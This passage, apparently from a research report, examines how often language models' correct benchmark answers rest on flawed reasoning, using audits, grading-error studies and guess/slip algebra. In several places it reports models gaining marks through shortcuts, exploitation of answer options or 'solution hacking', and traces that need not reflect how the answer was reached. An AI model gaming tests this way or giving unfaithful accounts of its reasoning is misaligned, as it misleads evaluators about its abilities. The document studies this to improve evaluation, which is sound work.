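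Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs independently, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge is wrong with probability p, and the mistakes are independent, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p = 5%, which is more likely to be too low than too high. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and two judges can easily overlook the same subtle error and wrongly agree. The true number of faulty proofs is therefore probably somewhat larger than the number the judges found.

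One part of the corpus covers 112 problems from MathArena, the final-answer platform from the first section. The team kept only solutions with a correct final answer, running a model again where necessary, and judges then checked whether each one was a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. Between 30% and 40% of o3's correct answers therefore lacked a valid proof, compared with 8% or 9% of Gemini's, depending on whether the drops are percentage points or shares of the correct answers.

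Sheng and colleagues set a higher standard with IneqMath, the test of inequalities from the previous section. They ran 29 models on its 200 problems and asked for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". One LLM judge checked the answer. Four more looked for conclusions drawn from examples, gaps in the logic, rounded numbers used where exact ones were needed, and miscalculations. A solution counted as correct overall only if it passed all five judges.

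| Model | Correct answer | Passed all five judges | Correct answers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 14% |

Grok 3 mini had the most correct answers, and o3 had the most solutions that passed every judge. Gemini scored low because it often exceeded its 10,000-token output limit. Its 14% failure rate is based on only 14 correct answers, two of which had solutions that failed. Even so, o3 again had a much larger share of unproved correct answers than Gemini, although people judged the solutions in one audit and language models judged them in the other.

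The IneqMath judges mostly flagged gaps in the argument. Among all solutions, including those with wrong answers, 85.0% had a logical gap on average and only 6.8% had a miscalculation. Gaps are also likely on this test because a model can often find the answer by trying numbers, as in the example in the previous section. A rate of 92% on such problems therefore doesn't mean that 92% of Grok's answers relied on a false claim.

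The judges also make mistakes. On solutions that people had labelled, the first three step judges agreed with the labels 91% to 96% of the time, but the calculation judge agreed only 71% of the time. A solution has to pass every judge, so one false alarm is enough to fail it.

### Two results for the same school problems

Advani (2026) reports in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* that 50% to 69% of correct answers from small models rest on "fundamentally flawed reasoning". Advani tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, school science questions and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. The average on GSM8K alone was 55.4%, whereas annotators for ProcessBench had found errors in 3.5% of correct GSM8K solutions.

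The larger size of some ProcessBench models can't explain a sixteenfold difference, since Zheng and colleagues saw no large differences between their models. The difference more likely comes from how solutions were judged. Advani had three language models, including GPT-4o-mini, score each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. A solution counted as flawed if its steps averaged less than 0.8.

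A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75 and is classed as flawed. If the model adds a fifth step that restates the answer, the average rises to exactly 0.8 and the solution passes despite the mistake. A cut-off on an average can therefore miss a fatal error in a long solution. It can also fail a short solution that proves its answer but gets several half-marks for loose wording. Advani acknowledges that averaging can miss failures of the solution as a whole.

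The threshold doesn't explain all of the difference, because a five-step solution falls below 0.8 only if more than one step is wrong or several are partly flawed. Either these judges marked many flaws where the annotators found none, or the prompts produced much worse reasoning. Advani reports a kappa of 0.657 for agreement among the judges, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three models can agree with one another and all be too harsh, so comparing their judgments with human labels on the same steps would be a better test of their accuracy.

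In Advani's example of the problem, a model is asked for 15% of 80. It writes 80 × 0.2 = 12 and answers 12. The answer is correct, but the multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. The model is therefore very unlikely to have got 12 from the calculation it wrote.

### Errors that the answer doesn't depend on

Yeadon and colleagues audited the newer models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 154 traces with correct answers, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two. The error rate is therefore 15.6% if any false step counts as an error, or 1.3% if only a failed argument does.

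One of the two failures was the violin question. In the other, the model had to count how many values in a series lie below 14. It concluded by a faulty argument that the values come in equal pairs. The two values in question actually differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

Even experts found it difficult to agree on where the errors were. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces, and two language models labelled all of them after debating each other. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a trace contained an error in 79.3% of cases. Where both labels gave a step, it was the same one about half the time. The lead author settled the disagreements, including 16 of the 24 labels on correct-answer traces, without seeing which side had proposed which label. Annotators in a pilot disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries something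 and drops it. Eight of the 24 errors were in exploratory passages or were repaired later. The 15.6% could easily have been a few points higher or lower with another referee. The 1.3% rests on two cases, so a true rate of 4% would not be surprising.

Long traces from reasoning models contain many errors of this harmless kind. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps how each step in a trace depends on earlier steps, and finds that the final answer does not depend on most of the errors. Often the model tries a wrong approach and then abandons it. In a multiple-choice chemistry question, a model may even rely on the wrong structure for a molecule and still pick the right option.

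*Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of language models to identify defects, and which of them were fatal, in traces by NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on the 2026 AIME, where the model answers 80% of problems correctly. Traces with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, so at most 17% of these traces contained a fatal defect, and fewer if some contained several. Traces with wrong answers averaged 4.86 defects, 2.31 of them fatal. The panel had no access to human labels here, but the higher rate of fatal defects in traces with wrong answers is what we would expect if the "fatal" label is meaningful.

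### Medicine and general knowledge

Doctors who rely on a model's diagnosis usually want to know the reasons for it, so several teams have asked clinicians to grade models' explanations. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model chose the right option in 81.6% of them, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material.

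The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason to an answer, each under its own heading. One physician from the relevant specialty, who had the official explanation, graded each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect. At least one part was flawed in 35.5% of the cases where the model chose the right answer. The description of the image was flawed in 27.2%, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In a case of malignant syphilis, for example, the model made the right diagnosis but didn't notice that two pictures showed the same kind of lesion from different angles. Such flaws are often small, and the grading guidelines count a part that misses minor details as "partially correct".

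The physicians who answered more of the quiz questions correctly also found more flaws, with a rank correlation of 0.917 across the nine specialties. Each specialty had only one physician, so the subject matter could explain part of this, but it is what we would expect if weaker graders overlook errors. In that case, a low error rate can mean either that the reasoning was good or that the grader didn't know enough to spot the errors.

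Newer medical results differ. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review, cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which 95% of a model's diagnoses were correct, but experts found clinically incorrect steps in about 68% of its traces. Even if all the wrong diagnoses had such steps, at least 63% of all cases would still combine a correct diagnosis with an incorrect step, which is about two thirds of the correct diagnoses. In *MERLIN-DDx* (2026), by contrast, clinicians judged about 92% of a model's diagnostic explanations valid across 42 hospital admissions, though this figure does not separate right diagnoses from wrong ones. The same clinicians also checked the model's explanations for the exact code a hospital would use to record the diagnosis, and found that only 67% supported the code. The model and patients were the same, but more explanations failed because the question was narrower.

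*From Scores to Steps* (2025) examines medical calculations, such as a risk score worked out from a patient's record. The original benchmark accepted any number within a wide margin of the reference answer. A step-by-step check of the formula, the patient's values and the arithmetic revealed a response that gave the correct number but had several invented figures in its working.

In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) looked for traces that don't support their own final answers, using questions on history, politics and general facts in six languages. They removed the final answer from each trace and had an automatic judge pick the option that the rest of the trace supported. A trace counted as inconsistent if the judge picked a different option or none. Depending on the model, this happened in 0.9% to 3.1% of English responses and 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean ones. It was more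 common when the answer was wrong. These low rates don't conflict with the higher ones from medicine, because a consistent trace can still be full of false claims. The rates are also uncertain, because the judge picked the same option as human annotators in only 62.5% of 24 test cases, and all non-English responses were machine-translated before judging, which may have added inconsistencies.

### Why the percentages can't be averaged

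| Audit | Solutions | Who judged | What counted as a fault | Correct answers with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 12 older open models, four sets of mathematics problems | Three to five doctoral-level annotators | A false or unjustified step | 3.5% to 51.8%, rising with difficulty |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Leading models of 2025, 112 competition problems | Former olympiad contestants | No valid proof | 8% or 9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 30% to 40% (o3) |
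| Sheng and colleagues | 29 models of 2025 or earlier, 200 inequalities | Four LLM judges for the steps | Any of four flaws, mostly gaps | 14% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 43% (o3), 92% (Grok 3 mini) |
| Advani | Three small models, school mathematics, facts and science | Three LLM judges | Average step score below 0.8 | 50% to 69%, by model |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three leading models of 2026, 79 physics questions | Physicists and two language models, with a referee | A false step anywhere, or a failed argument | 15.6%, or 1.3% |
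| *Reasoning Jury* | Nemotron 3 Super, AIME 2026 | A panel of language models | A fatal defect | At most 17% |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V, 207 medical picture quizzes | One physician per question | A flaw in any of three parts | 35.5% |

The fifth column has a different meaning in each row. For example, the model in the previous section found f(x) = kx by testing simple forms but never showed that no other function works. Nothing it wrote was false, so the trace has no error under Yeadon and colleagues' rules. Zheng and colleagues' annotators could mark it for a missing justification, the judges of the Open Proof Corpus would have to reject it as a proof, and IneqMath's logical-gap judge is meant to catch this kind of omission. It might well pass under Advani's scoring, since each step is true. The same solution would therefore raise the rate in some rows and lower it in others.

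Partial marks have a similar effect. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on a scale up to 1, with a pass mark of 0.9. In analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with limits, models often averaged about 0.88, but the share of their proofs that passed was much lower. An examiner who gives marks for good ideas would judge the same proofs very differently from one who requires every implication to be in place.

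The samples differ too. Zheng and colleagues deliberately mixed strong and weak models, so their percentages describe a collection that no single user would encounter. The Open Proof Corpus team reran models that had missed the answer, which gave them more chances to reach it by luck and may have raised the share of correct answers without proofs. Yeadon and colleagues probably lowered their rate by removing multiple-choice and pure recall questions, which can be answered correctly with little or no reasoning. The solution-hacking rates in the previous section depend on yet another definition and on a judge with known errors.

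Comparisons within one audit are safer, because the graders and the rules stay the same. In the audits that compared levels of difficulty, errors behind correct answers became more common as problems got harder. Models with similar answer accuracy can also differ a great deal in how often they prove their answers, as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It is much harder to tell whether the newest models make fewer of these errors, because nobody has graded old and new models on the same problems by the same rules. The 1.3% for the leading models of 2026 is not directly comparable with the 51.8% for the open models of 2024, because only the 2024 figure counts incomplete arguments and harmless errors.

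### Correct work that is marked wrong

An answer check can also reject a solution whose reasoning is sound. The fault must then be in the question, the reference answer or the comparison of answers, or the model has answered a slightly different question. In ProcessBench, fewer than 1% of solutions had a wrong answer but no error that the annotators could find. Most were solutions to olympiad problems. Zheng and colleagues discarded these solutions, so they did not determine how many of the reference answers were wrong.

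For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields. On four benchmarks, they reviewed all 250 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In 143 cases, the question or its reference answer was defective. In another 95, both were fine, but the grader had rejected a correct answer. The model was wrong in the remaining 12 cases, or about 5%. Including two more benchmarks, where the experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, the totals are 194 defective questions or reference answers, 95 grading errors and 19 errors by the model.

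Most of the grading errors came from programs that compare formulas. In one problem, three equal balls tied together by a rope sit on a smooth table, with a fourth ball of the same weight P on top. The model gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the benchmark's program measured how many edits separate the two expressions and gave no credit.

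Defective questions often leave out a convention. One asks for the lowest energy of a magnetic model without specifying how the interaction strength multiplies the spins. Physicists use two conventions for this, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. An AI model that picks one and calculates correctly has, at best, an even chance of matching the stored answer.

The corrections raised scores substantially. On PHYBench, the source of the rope problem, GPT-5.6-Sol went from 26.5% to 90.2%, although the team had also dropped 13 of the 100 questions. On CritPt, a set of 70 research-level problems, the model's published score was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official solutions, so they worked out their own for 56 problems. The model scored 82.6% on these before they repaired any questions. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full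 set, about twice the published score.

The 5% shouldn't be taken as the usual share of real mistakes among rejected answers, because the selection favoured questions where the reference answer is wrong or the grader can't read the right one. Those are the questions where a strong model is most likely to fail every attempt. A real mistake is more likely when the model fails once and succeeds on other attempts. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still got about a fifth of its attempts wrong on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The reviewers also judged only the answers, so some of the 95 correct answers that the graders rejected may well have false steps behind them, as some of the accepted ones do.

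There is less evidence about sound reasoning itself. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 90% of questions correctly, and reviewers classed most of its errors as clinically reasonable answers, especially when it had no options to choose from. A real case can have several defensible diagnoses, but the test accepts only one. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes one case in which a model's partly correct medical reasoning led to a wrong answer, and another in which flawed reasoning led to the right one. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a language model judged the reasoning in 480 attempts at visual puzzles, and in 38% of them the quality of the reasoning didn't match the correctness of the answer. That figure combines both kinds of mismatch, so it doesn't show which was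 more common.

Some wrong answers come from working that is correct until the last line. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol kept missing after the corrections. One asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that count the symmetries of certain diagrams in particle physics. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but then added their reciprocals instead and answered a little over 0.09.

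## What can be concluded from answer accuracy alone?

Answer checks accept some faulty reasoning and reject some sound solutions. A benchmark score reflects both kinds of error but doesn't show how many there were of each. Simple algebra shows how much uncertainty this creates.

### One equation with three unknowns

Let A be answer accuracy, and let V be the share of problems that the model solved soundly, meaning that valid reasoning established the right answer. The guess rate, g, is the probability that the model is marked correct on a problem it did not solve soundly, by any route, including blind guessing, recall or a false rule. The slip rate, s, is the probability that the model is marked wrong on a problem it solved soundly.

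The model gets the mark on a fraction 1 − s of the problems it solved soundly and on a fraction g of the rest. Adding the two gives

A = V(1 − s) + (1 − V)g

and solving for V gives

V = (A − g)/(1 − s − g)

The second formula requires s + g < 1, which means that sound work is more likely than unsound work to earn the mark.

The test measures only A, and one observed number can't determine three unknowns. It can still set limits if something else is known about the other two. Suppose there are no slips, so that V = (A − g)/(1 − g). This falls as g rises. If g is at most some value G, smaller than A, then

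(A − G)/(1 − G) ≤ V ≤ A

If g could be as high as A, the lower limit is zero, because unsound work could account for the whole score. For a score of 80% and no slips, the possibilities look like this:

| Guess rate g | Share soundly solved V | Share of correct answers soundly reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model solves about 73 of 100 problems with sound reasoning and gets about 7 of the other 27 right without it. So if we pick one of the 80 correct answers at random, the probability that the model reached it by sound reasoning is 0.92.

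That probability is an average over the whole test, and it is usually lower for hard problems. Suppose the model solves the easy half of the problems soundly every time and solves 47% of the hard half soundly. With g = 0.25, it gets 60% of the hard half right, so its overall accuracy is still 80%. But the probability that it reached a correct answer to a hard problem soundly is 0.47/0.60, or 0.78.

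Blind guessing on questions with four options gives a guess rate of 0.25, but other routes can raise it well above that. The pupil who strikes out matching digits has a guess rate of 100% on the four fractions where the rule works and 1.6% on all 252, so g depends on the test as much as on the solver.

Once graders have read the solutions, g can be calculated by dividing the number of unsound solutions that got the mark by the total number of unsound solutions. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics audit, 24 of the 107 traces with a false step had the right answer, so g was 22%. If a trace counts as unsound only when its argument fails, g was 2 out of 85, or about 2%. The score was 65% under both standards, but V was 55% under the first and 64% under the second.

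On IneqMath, the test of inequalities, Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed every judge. This makes g, the share of unsound solutions that still reach the correct answer, about 70%, compared with 20% for o3. A reader who assumed that g was at most one in six, the rate for blind guessing among six options, would have concluded that Grok 3 mini solved at least 66% of the problems soundly. The judges were strict and made mistakes, which may account for part of the gap between 66% and 6%, but the assumption about guessing would still have been badly wrong.

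Counting a question as solved if any of several attempts is right also raises g. If each unsound attempt has a 25% chance of the right answer and the attempts are independent, at least one of four is right with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Ansari and colleagues corrected the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and report that, on the corrected set, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7% per attempt and solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four attempts. The higher figure is weaker evidence of sound reasoning.

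### When the score is too low

Accuracy is an upper limit on V only if there are no slips. V exceeds A when slips lose more marks than guesses gain, that is, when Vs > (1 − V)g. With A = 0.80, g = 0.25 and s = 0.10, V is 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85.

Slip rates can be much higher than 10%. Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of 100 PHYBench questions, and the benchmark's own program accepted an answer to 44 of them. Experts judged 13 of the other 56 questions defective. The model had answered 40 of the remaining 43 correctly. The program therefore scored the model at 51% on the 87 usable questions, although the model had answered 97% of them correctly. If all 84 right answers came from sound reasoning, the slip rate was 40/84, or 48%.

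Faults in the questions and reference answers can be just as common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. A month earlier, Epoch AI had posted a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review was flagging fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Ansari and colleagues judged 86 of 202 physics questions (43%) from Humanity's Last Exam defective. By contrast, the experts who labelled solutions for Ren and colleagues found defects in about 3% of the problems they saw, but their task was to look for shortcuts.

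Correcting such faults usually raises scores. *HLE-Verified* reports average gains of 7 to 10 percentage points across eight models, and 30 to 40 points on the questions with faulty statements or answers. But a wrong reference answer can give marks to a model that makes the same mistake. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), some reference answers treat depreciation or percentage growth as linear, so a model that leaves out compounding gets the mark.

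Errors in a benchmark's reference answers can cause a model that reasons correctly to score lower than one that doesn't. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined RuleArena, a test in which a model has to calculate taxes by applying written rules. The program that computed the reference answers had left out an instruction to replace a negative amount on one line with zero. Restoring the instruction changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Under the old answers, a model that followed every rule could score at most 91%, while a model that omitted the same instruction as the program could score 100%.

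An audit that reviews only rejected answers can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it will miss wrong answers that were marked correct. Ansari and colleagues sent their reviewers 250 rejected answers, but not the 252 that the graders had accepted in the same runs. Some of the accepted answers may match a wrong reference answer, so the corrected scores could be a little too high.

### What examiners do about guessing

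Examiners faced the problem of lucky answers long before language models existed. Their traditional remedy, as Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, is to subtract a fraction of the wrong answers from the right ones:

corrected score = R − W/(C − 1)

R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and C the number of options per question. Someone who guesses blindly among four options gets, on average, one question right for every three wrong, so the correction treats every three wrong answers as a sign of one lucky right answer. With 80 right and 20 wrong, the corrected score is 80 − 20/3, or 73.3. This equals V in the second row of the table above, because the correction is the formula for V with s = 0 and g = 1/C.

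The correction assumes that people either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible". Frary describes someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option in each. On average, this person gets five right and ten wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔ instead of zero. Misinformation has the opposite effect, because people who firmly believe a wrong answer do worse than chance. Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a severe misnomer, because the result doesn't estimate what people would have scored without guessing.

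The correction also can't change a ranking if everyone answers every question, because it then lowers scores by a fixed rule that keeps them in the same order. Language models nearly always answer unless their instructions allow them to abstain, so applying the correction to a leaderboard would spread out the scores without changing the ranking.

### Why rankings can change

The order stays the same only because the correction uses one guess rate for every model. Suppose one model scores 80% with a guess rate of 0.60 and another scores 70% with a guess rate of 0.25. Assuming no slips, the first solved 50% of the problems with sound reasoning and the second solved 60%.

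Something similar happened in Ren and colleagues' audit of shortcuts. They calculated a "derivation-adjusted accuracy", which gives credit only for correct answers that their panel of language models did not flag as shortcuts. The three models with the highest adjusted scores were these:

| Model | Answer accuracy | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% |
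| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 40.4% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of the 11 models, but came third after the adjustment. The new order is also uncertain, because with roughly 320 solutions per model, gaps of one to four points may be due to chance. The panel's errors add to the uncertainty, as does the fact that Gemini's solutions were harder to flag. GPT-5.5 had 21% of its correct answers flagged, compared with 11% for Kimi-K3, and that difference is harder to put down to chance. A small lead in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model reasons better, even when the sample is large enough to make the lead itself reliable.

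### Estimating guesses and slips from many answers

Psychologists who want to know which skills a pupil has use statistical models that estimate guess and slip rates from answers. One of the simplest is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy output 'and' gate". The "and" means a question requires all its listed skills. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, define a question's slip rate as the probability that someone with all the required skills gets it wrong, and its guess rate as the probability that someone who lacks at least one of them gets it right.

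With one question and one skill, DINA has the same difficulty as a benchmark score. The only data point is the share of people who answered correctly, but there are three unknowns: the guess rate, the slip rate and the share of people who have the skill. A second question helps because people who have the skill tend to get both right, but it also adds its own guess and slip rates, making five unknowns. Two questions produce four patterns of right and wrong answers, and since the shares of the patterns add up to 1, only three of them are independent. Three questions give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough.

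With several skills, counting isn't sufficient. Gu and Xu proved that the data determine all the unknowns exactly when three conditions hold:

1. Each skill has at least one question that requires that skill and no other.
2. At least three questions require each skill.
3. After setting aside one single-skill question for each skill, no two skills are required by exactly the same remaining questions.

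They simulated a test that breaks the third condition, with ten questions covering two skills. One question needs only the first skill, another needs only the second, and the other eight need both. The true guess rate was 0.2 for every question. With 100,000 simulated test-takers, guess rates of 0.199 and 0.201 for the two single-skill questions fitted the data no better than 0.321 and 0.046. More test-takers would not have helped, because the fault was in the test's design.

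These conditions assume that the tester knows which skills each question requires. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) extends the theory to tests where the tester must infer the required skills from the answers too. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, applied DINA in this way to the marks of 2,765 language models on 903 of the hardest problems in MATH. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of the questions and worked solutions, then revised the grouping using the pattern of marks. Because 28 skills have about 268 million possible combinations, they estimated each model's skills directly rather than how common each combination is.

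One model's score on one benchmark is far too little data to fit DINA, and even data from thousands of models wouldn't let DINA measure V. DINA infers a skill from a pattern of correct answers, so it can't distinguish the skill from a false rule that works on every question requiring it. Benny's rule for placing the decimal point gave correct products, so DINA would classify him as able to multiply decimals. DINA also treats a skilled person's careless mistake as a slip and still classifies the person as skilled, but a solution with a careless mistake that spoils the answer isn't sound and doesn't count towards V.

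### From a score to a claim

Scores alone can't show how a model earned them, so testers need an argument to get from a score to a claim about reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two influential theorists of testing, made such arguments central to their accounts of validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes them as judging validity by whether evidence adequately supports an interpretation of the scores. The same test can therefore support one claim but not another.

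Suppose someone claims that a model reasons well because it scored 80% on a set of competition problems. The argument has to go through several steps:

1. The marks reflect right and wrong answers.
2. The model would do about as well on similar problems.
3. It reached most of its right answers by sound reasoning.
4. It would also reason soundly about other kinds of problem.

The first step depends on the reference answers and the grader, and the second on how the problems were chosen and whether the model had seen them before. The third needs a limit on g or a reading of the solutions. The fourth needs tests on other kinds of problem. A strong result at one step can't make up for missing evidence at another. For example, proving that all the reference answers are correct would not show that the model wasn't guessing.

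Denny Borsboom, another theorist of testing, objects that this account makes validity so broad that it is hard to tell where anyone has established it. Borsboom prefers a causal criterion, under which a test is valid if the attribute it measures exists and produces the differences in scores. The four-fraction exam fails this criterion for the pupil, who earned the marks by striking out digits, not by understanding fractions. The criterion is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows whether "mathematical reasoning" is one attribute or many. *Establishing Construct Validity* points out that even Kane thought claims about theoretical attributes usually need a "nomological network", a theory of how the attribute relates to other attributes and to observable things.

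One common check is to see whether tests of the same ability agree. Bean and colleagues distinguish convergent validity, where scores correlate with those on tests of similar abilities, from discriminant validity, where they don't correlate with scores on tests of different ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses both in a simple equation:

x = Lf + e

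Here x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f is its list of underlying abilities, L is how strongly each benchmark depends on each ability, and e is the part of the scores that the abilities don't explain. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores in unrelated subjects.

Agreement between scores on answer-only tests shows that the scores share a cause, but that cause need not be sound reasoning. A model that is good at testing small cases and guessing the general formula would do well on all of them. A benchmark that grades proofs would be a better comparison, because this kind of guessing gets little credit there.

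### Which claims does a score support?

Answer accuracy is good evidence for claims about future answers. Frary describes a spelling test of 100 words drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Someone who spells 85 of them correctly can probably spell about 850 on the full list, with a likely range of roughly 780 to 920 according to sampling theory. This inference doesn't depend on how the person remembers the spellings, but it applies only to writing the words down. Frary notes that if the test had offered several spellings to choose from, only an experiment could show how much recognition and guessing had added to the score.

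Few benchmarks are random samples from a known list, so "similar problems" is less clearly defined for them than for the spelling test. The table sorts some common claims about a model that scores 80%.

| Claim | Support from the score |
|---|---|
| It will answer about 80% of similar problems correctly | Good, if the problems are representative and new to the model and the grading is reliable |
| It solved at least 73% of the problems soundly | Only with the assumption that g is at most 0.25 (slips would make the share higher, not lower) |
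| It solves more problems soundly than a model that scores 70% | Only if g and s are about the same for both models |
| This particular solution is sound | None without reading the solution |
| It will do as well on a different kind of problem | None without testing it on such problems |
| It used the method the problem was meant to test | None without evidence about the method |

The earlier result, a 0.92 probability that a correct answer came from sound reasoning, applies to a randomly chosen correct answer and depends on an assumed guess rate. It is consistent with the fourth claim because a particular problem may be much easier to guess than the average one, and nobody can tell from the score whether it is.

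Some evidence suggests that the quality of a model's reasoning helps predict how well it will do on other benchmarks. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, rated the traces in which models were most confident for coherence, factual accuracy and other qualities. Models with indistinguishable accuracy differed significantly in these ratings. Models with higher ratings on one benchmark also tended to do better on others, in both accuracy and reasoning quality. This is a tendency across models, so a highly rated model may still fail to transfer its ability to a new field.

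### When only the answer matters

The first claim in the table is enough for some purposes. If a user's questions resemble those in the test and a wrong answer does the same harm however the model reached it, A is the right figure to use, with no correction for guessing. Lucky answers, which raised the score, will keep occurring at the same rate and will benefit the user too.

Other questions test recall and require no derivation. Nwadike and colleagues cite one from MMLU that asks for the term for a sub-optimal but acceptable outcome of negotiations, which is "satisficing". When Ren and colleagues tried an early version of their shortcut judge on recall questions like this, it flagged 75.5% of the solutions, although recalling the answer was the intended method. They advise against using such audits on subjects that test recall.

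V matters when conditions change. Suppose two models both score 80% on a multiple-choice test, one with V = 0.73 and the other with V = 0.50. If the user's real questions have no options and there is no other way to guess, g falls to zero. If the models also make no slips and still solve the same problems soundly, the first model's accuracy drops to 73% and the second's to 50%, a difference that could not be predicted from their scores on the original test.

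### Matching the evidence to the claim

Nwadike and colleagues propose that researchers state how strong their evidence is whenever they claim that a model reasons. Level 0 evidence is a final-answer score, which they accept as evidence of task performance but not of reasoning. Even at this level, they want researchers to report the prompt, the number of attempts, the length limit and any tools the model could use. At Level 1, researchers also publish the model's reasoning traces but don't test them. This is still weak evidence, since a model can write a plausible trace that has little connection to how it reached its answer.

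At Level 2, a program or a judge checks each step, and the researchers report two figures. The step validity rate is the share of steps that pass in each solution, averaged over all solutions. The verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step passes. If one of two three-step solutions is entirely correct and the other has one bad step, the step validity rate is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 83%, but the verified solution rate is 50%.

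The verified solution rate is closer to V than answer accuracy is, but it can still differ from V. The model that found f(x) = kx by testing simple forms wrote nothing false, so its solution would pass unless the checker also looked for missing arguments. Conversely, a model that makes a mistake on a detour it later abandons would fail, even if the rest of its solution is a complete proof.

A valid trace may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model got its answer. For claims about that process, Nwadike and colleagues recommend a third figure, the rate at which the final answer changes as expected when researchers alter a step that should matter.

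## How can a test make a correct answer stronger evidence of reasoning?

A teacher who suspects that a pupil simplifies fractions by striking out matching digits can check without reading the working, by asking for 12/24 as well as 16/64. Benchmark designers can similarly test language models with questions on which a particular unsound method rarely gives the right answer, while still scoring only final answers. This lowers the guess rate g for that method but may not affect others.

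### Removing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much 27 models gained from multiple-choice options on 15 benchmarks. They compared each model's score with options to its score on the same questions without them. Blind guessing explains part of the difference. If a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly without the options, random guessing on the other 40% would bring it to 70%. If it actually scores 90% with the options, Raman and colleagues call the remaining 20 points exploitation. With k options and an accuracy of F without them:

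exploitation = (accuracy with options) − [F + (1 − F)/k]

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3 had less to gain, since it answered 77% of the questions without options. Choosing the option nearest to a slightly wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model needed the options to answer correctly. The options also contain clues of their own, since Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance when it saw them without the question.

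Grading errors may account for some of the gap. A program graded the free answers, and such programs can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, as PHYBench's did. Each wrongly rejected answer would be counted as exploitation.

MMLU-Pro has harder options than MMLU, and ten per question instead of four, but most models still beat chance when shown only the options. A better test lets the model reason first, then shows it the options and asks for a single letter. This test is hard to give to reasoning models because they start reasoning again when the options appear. According to the conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to its mistake.

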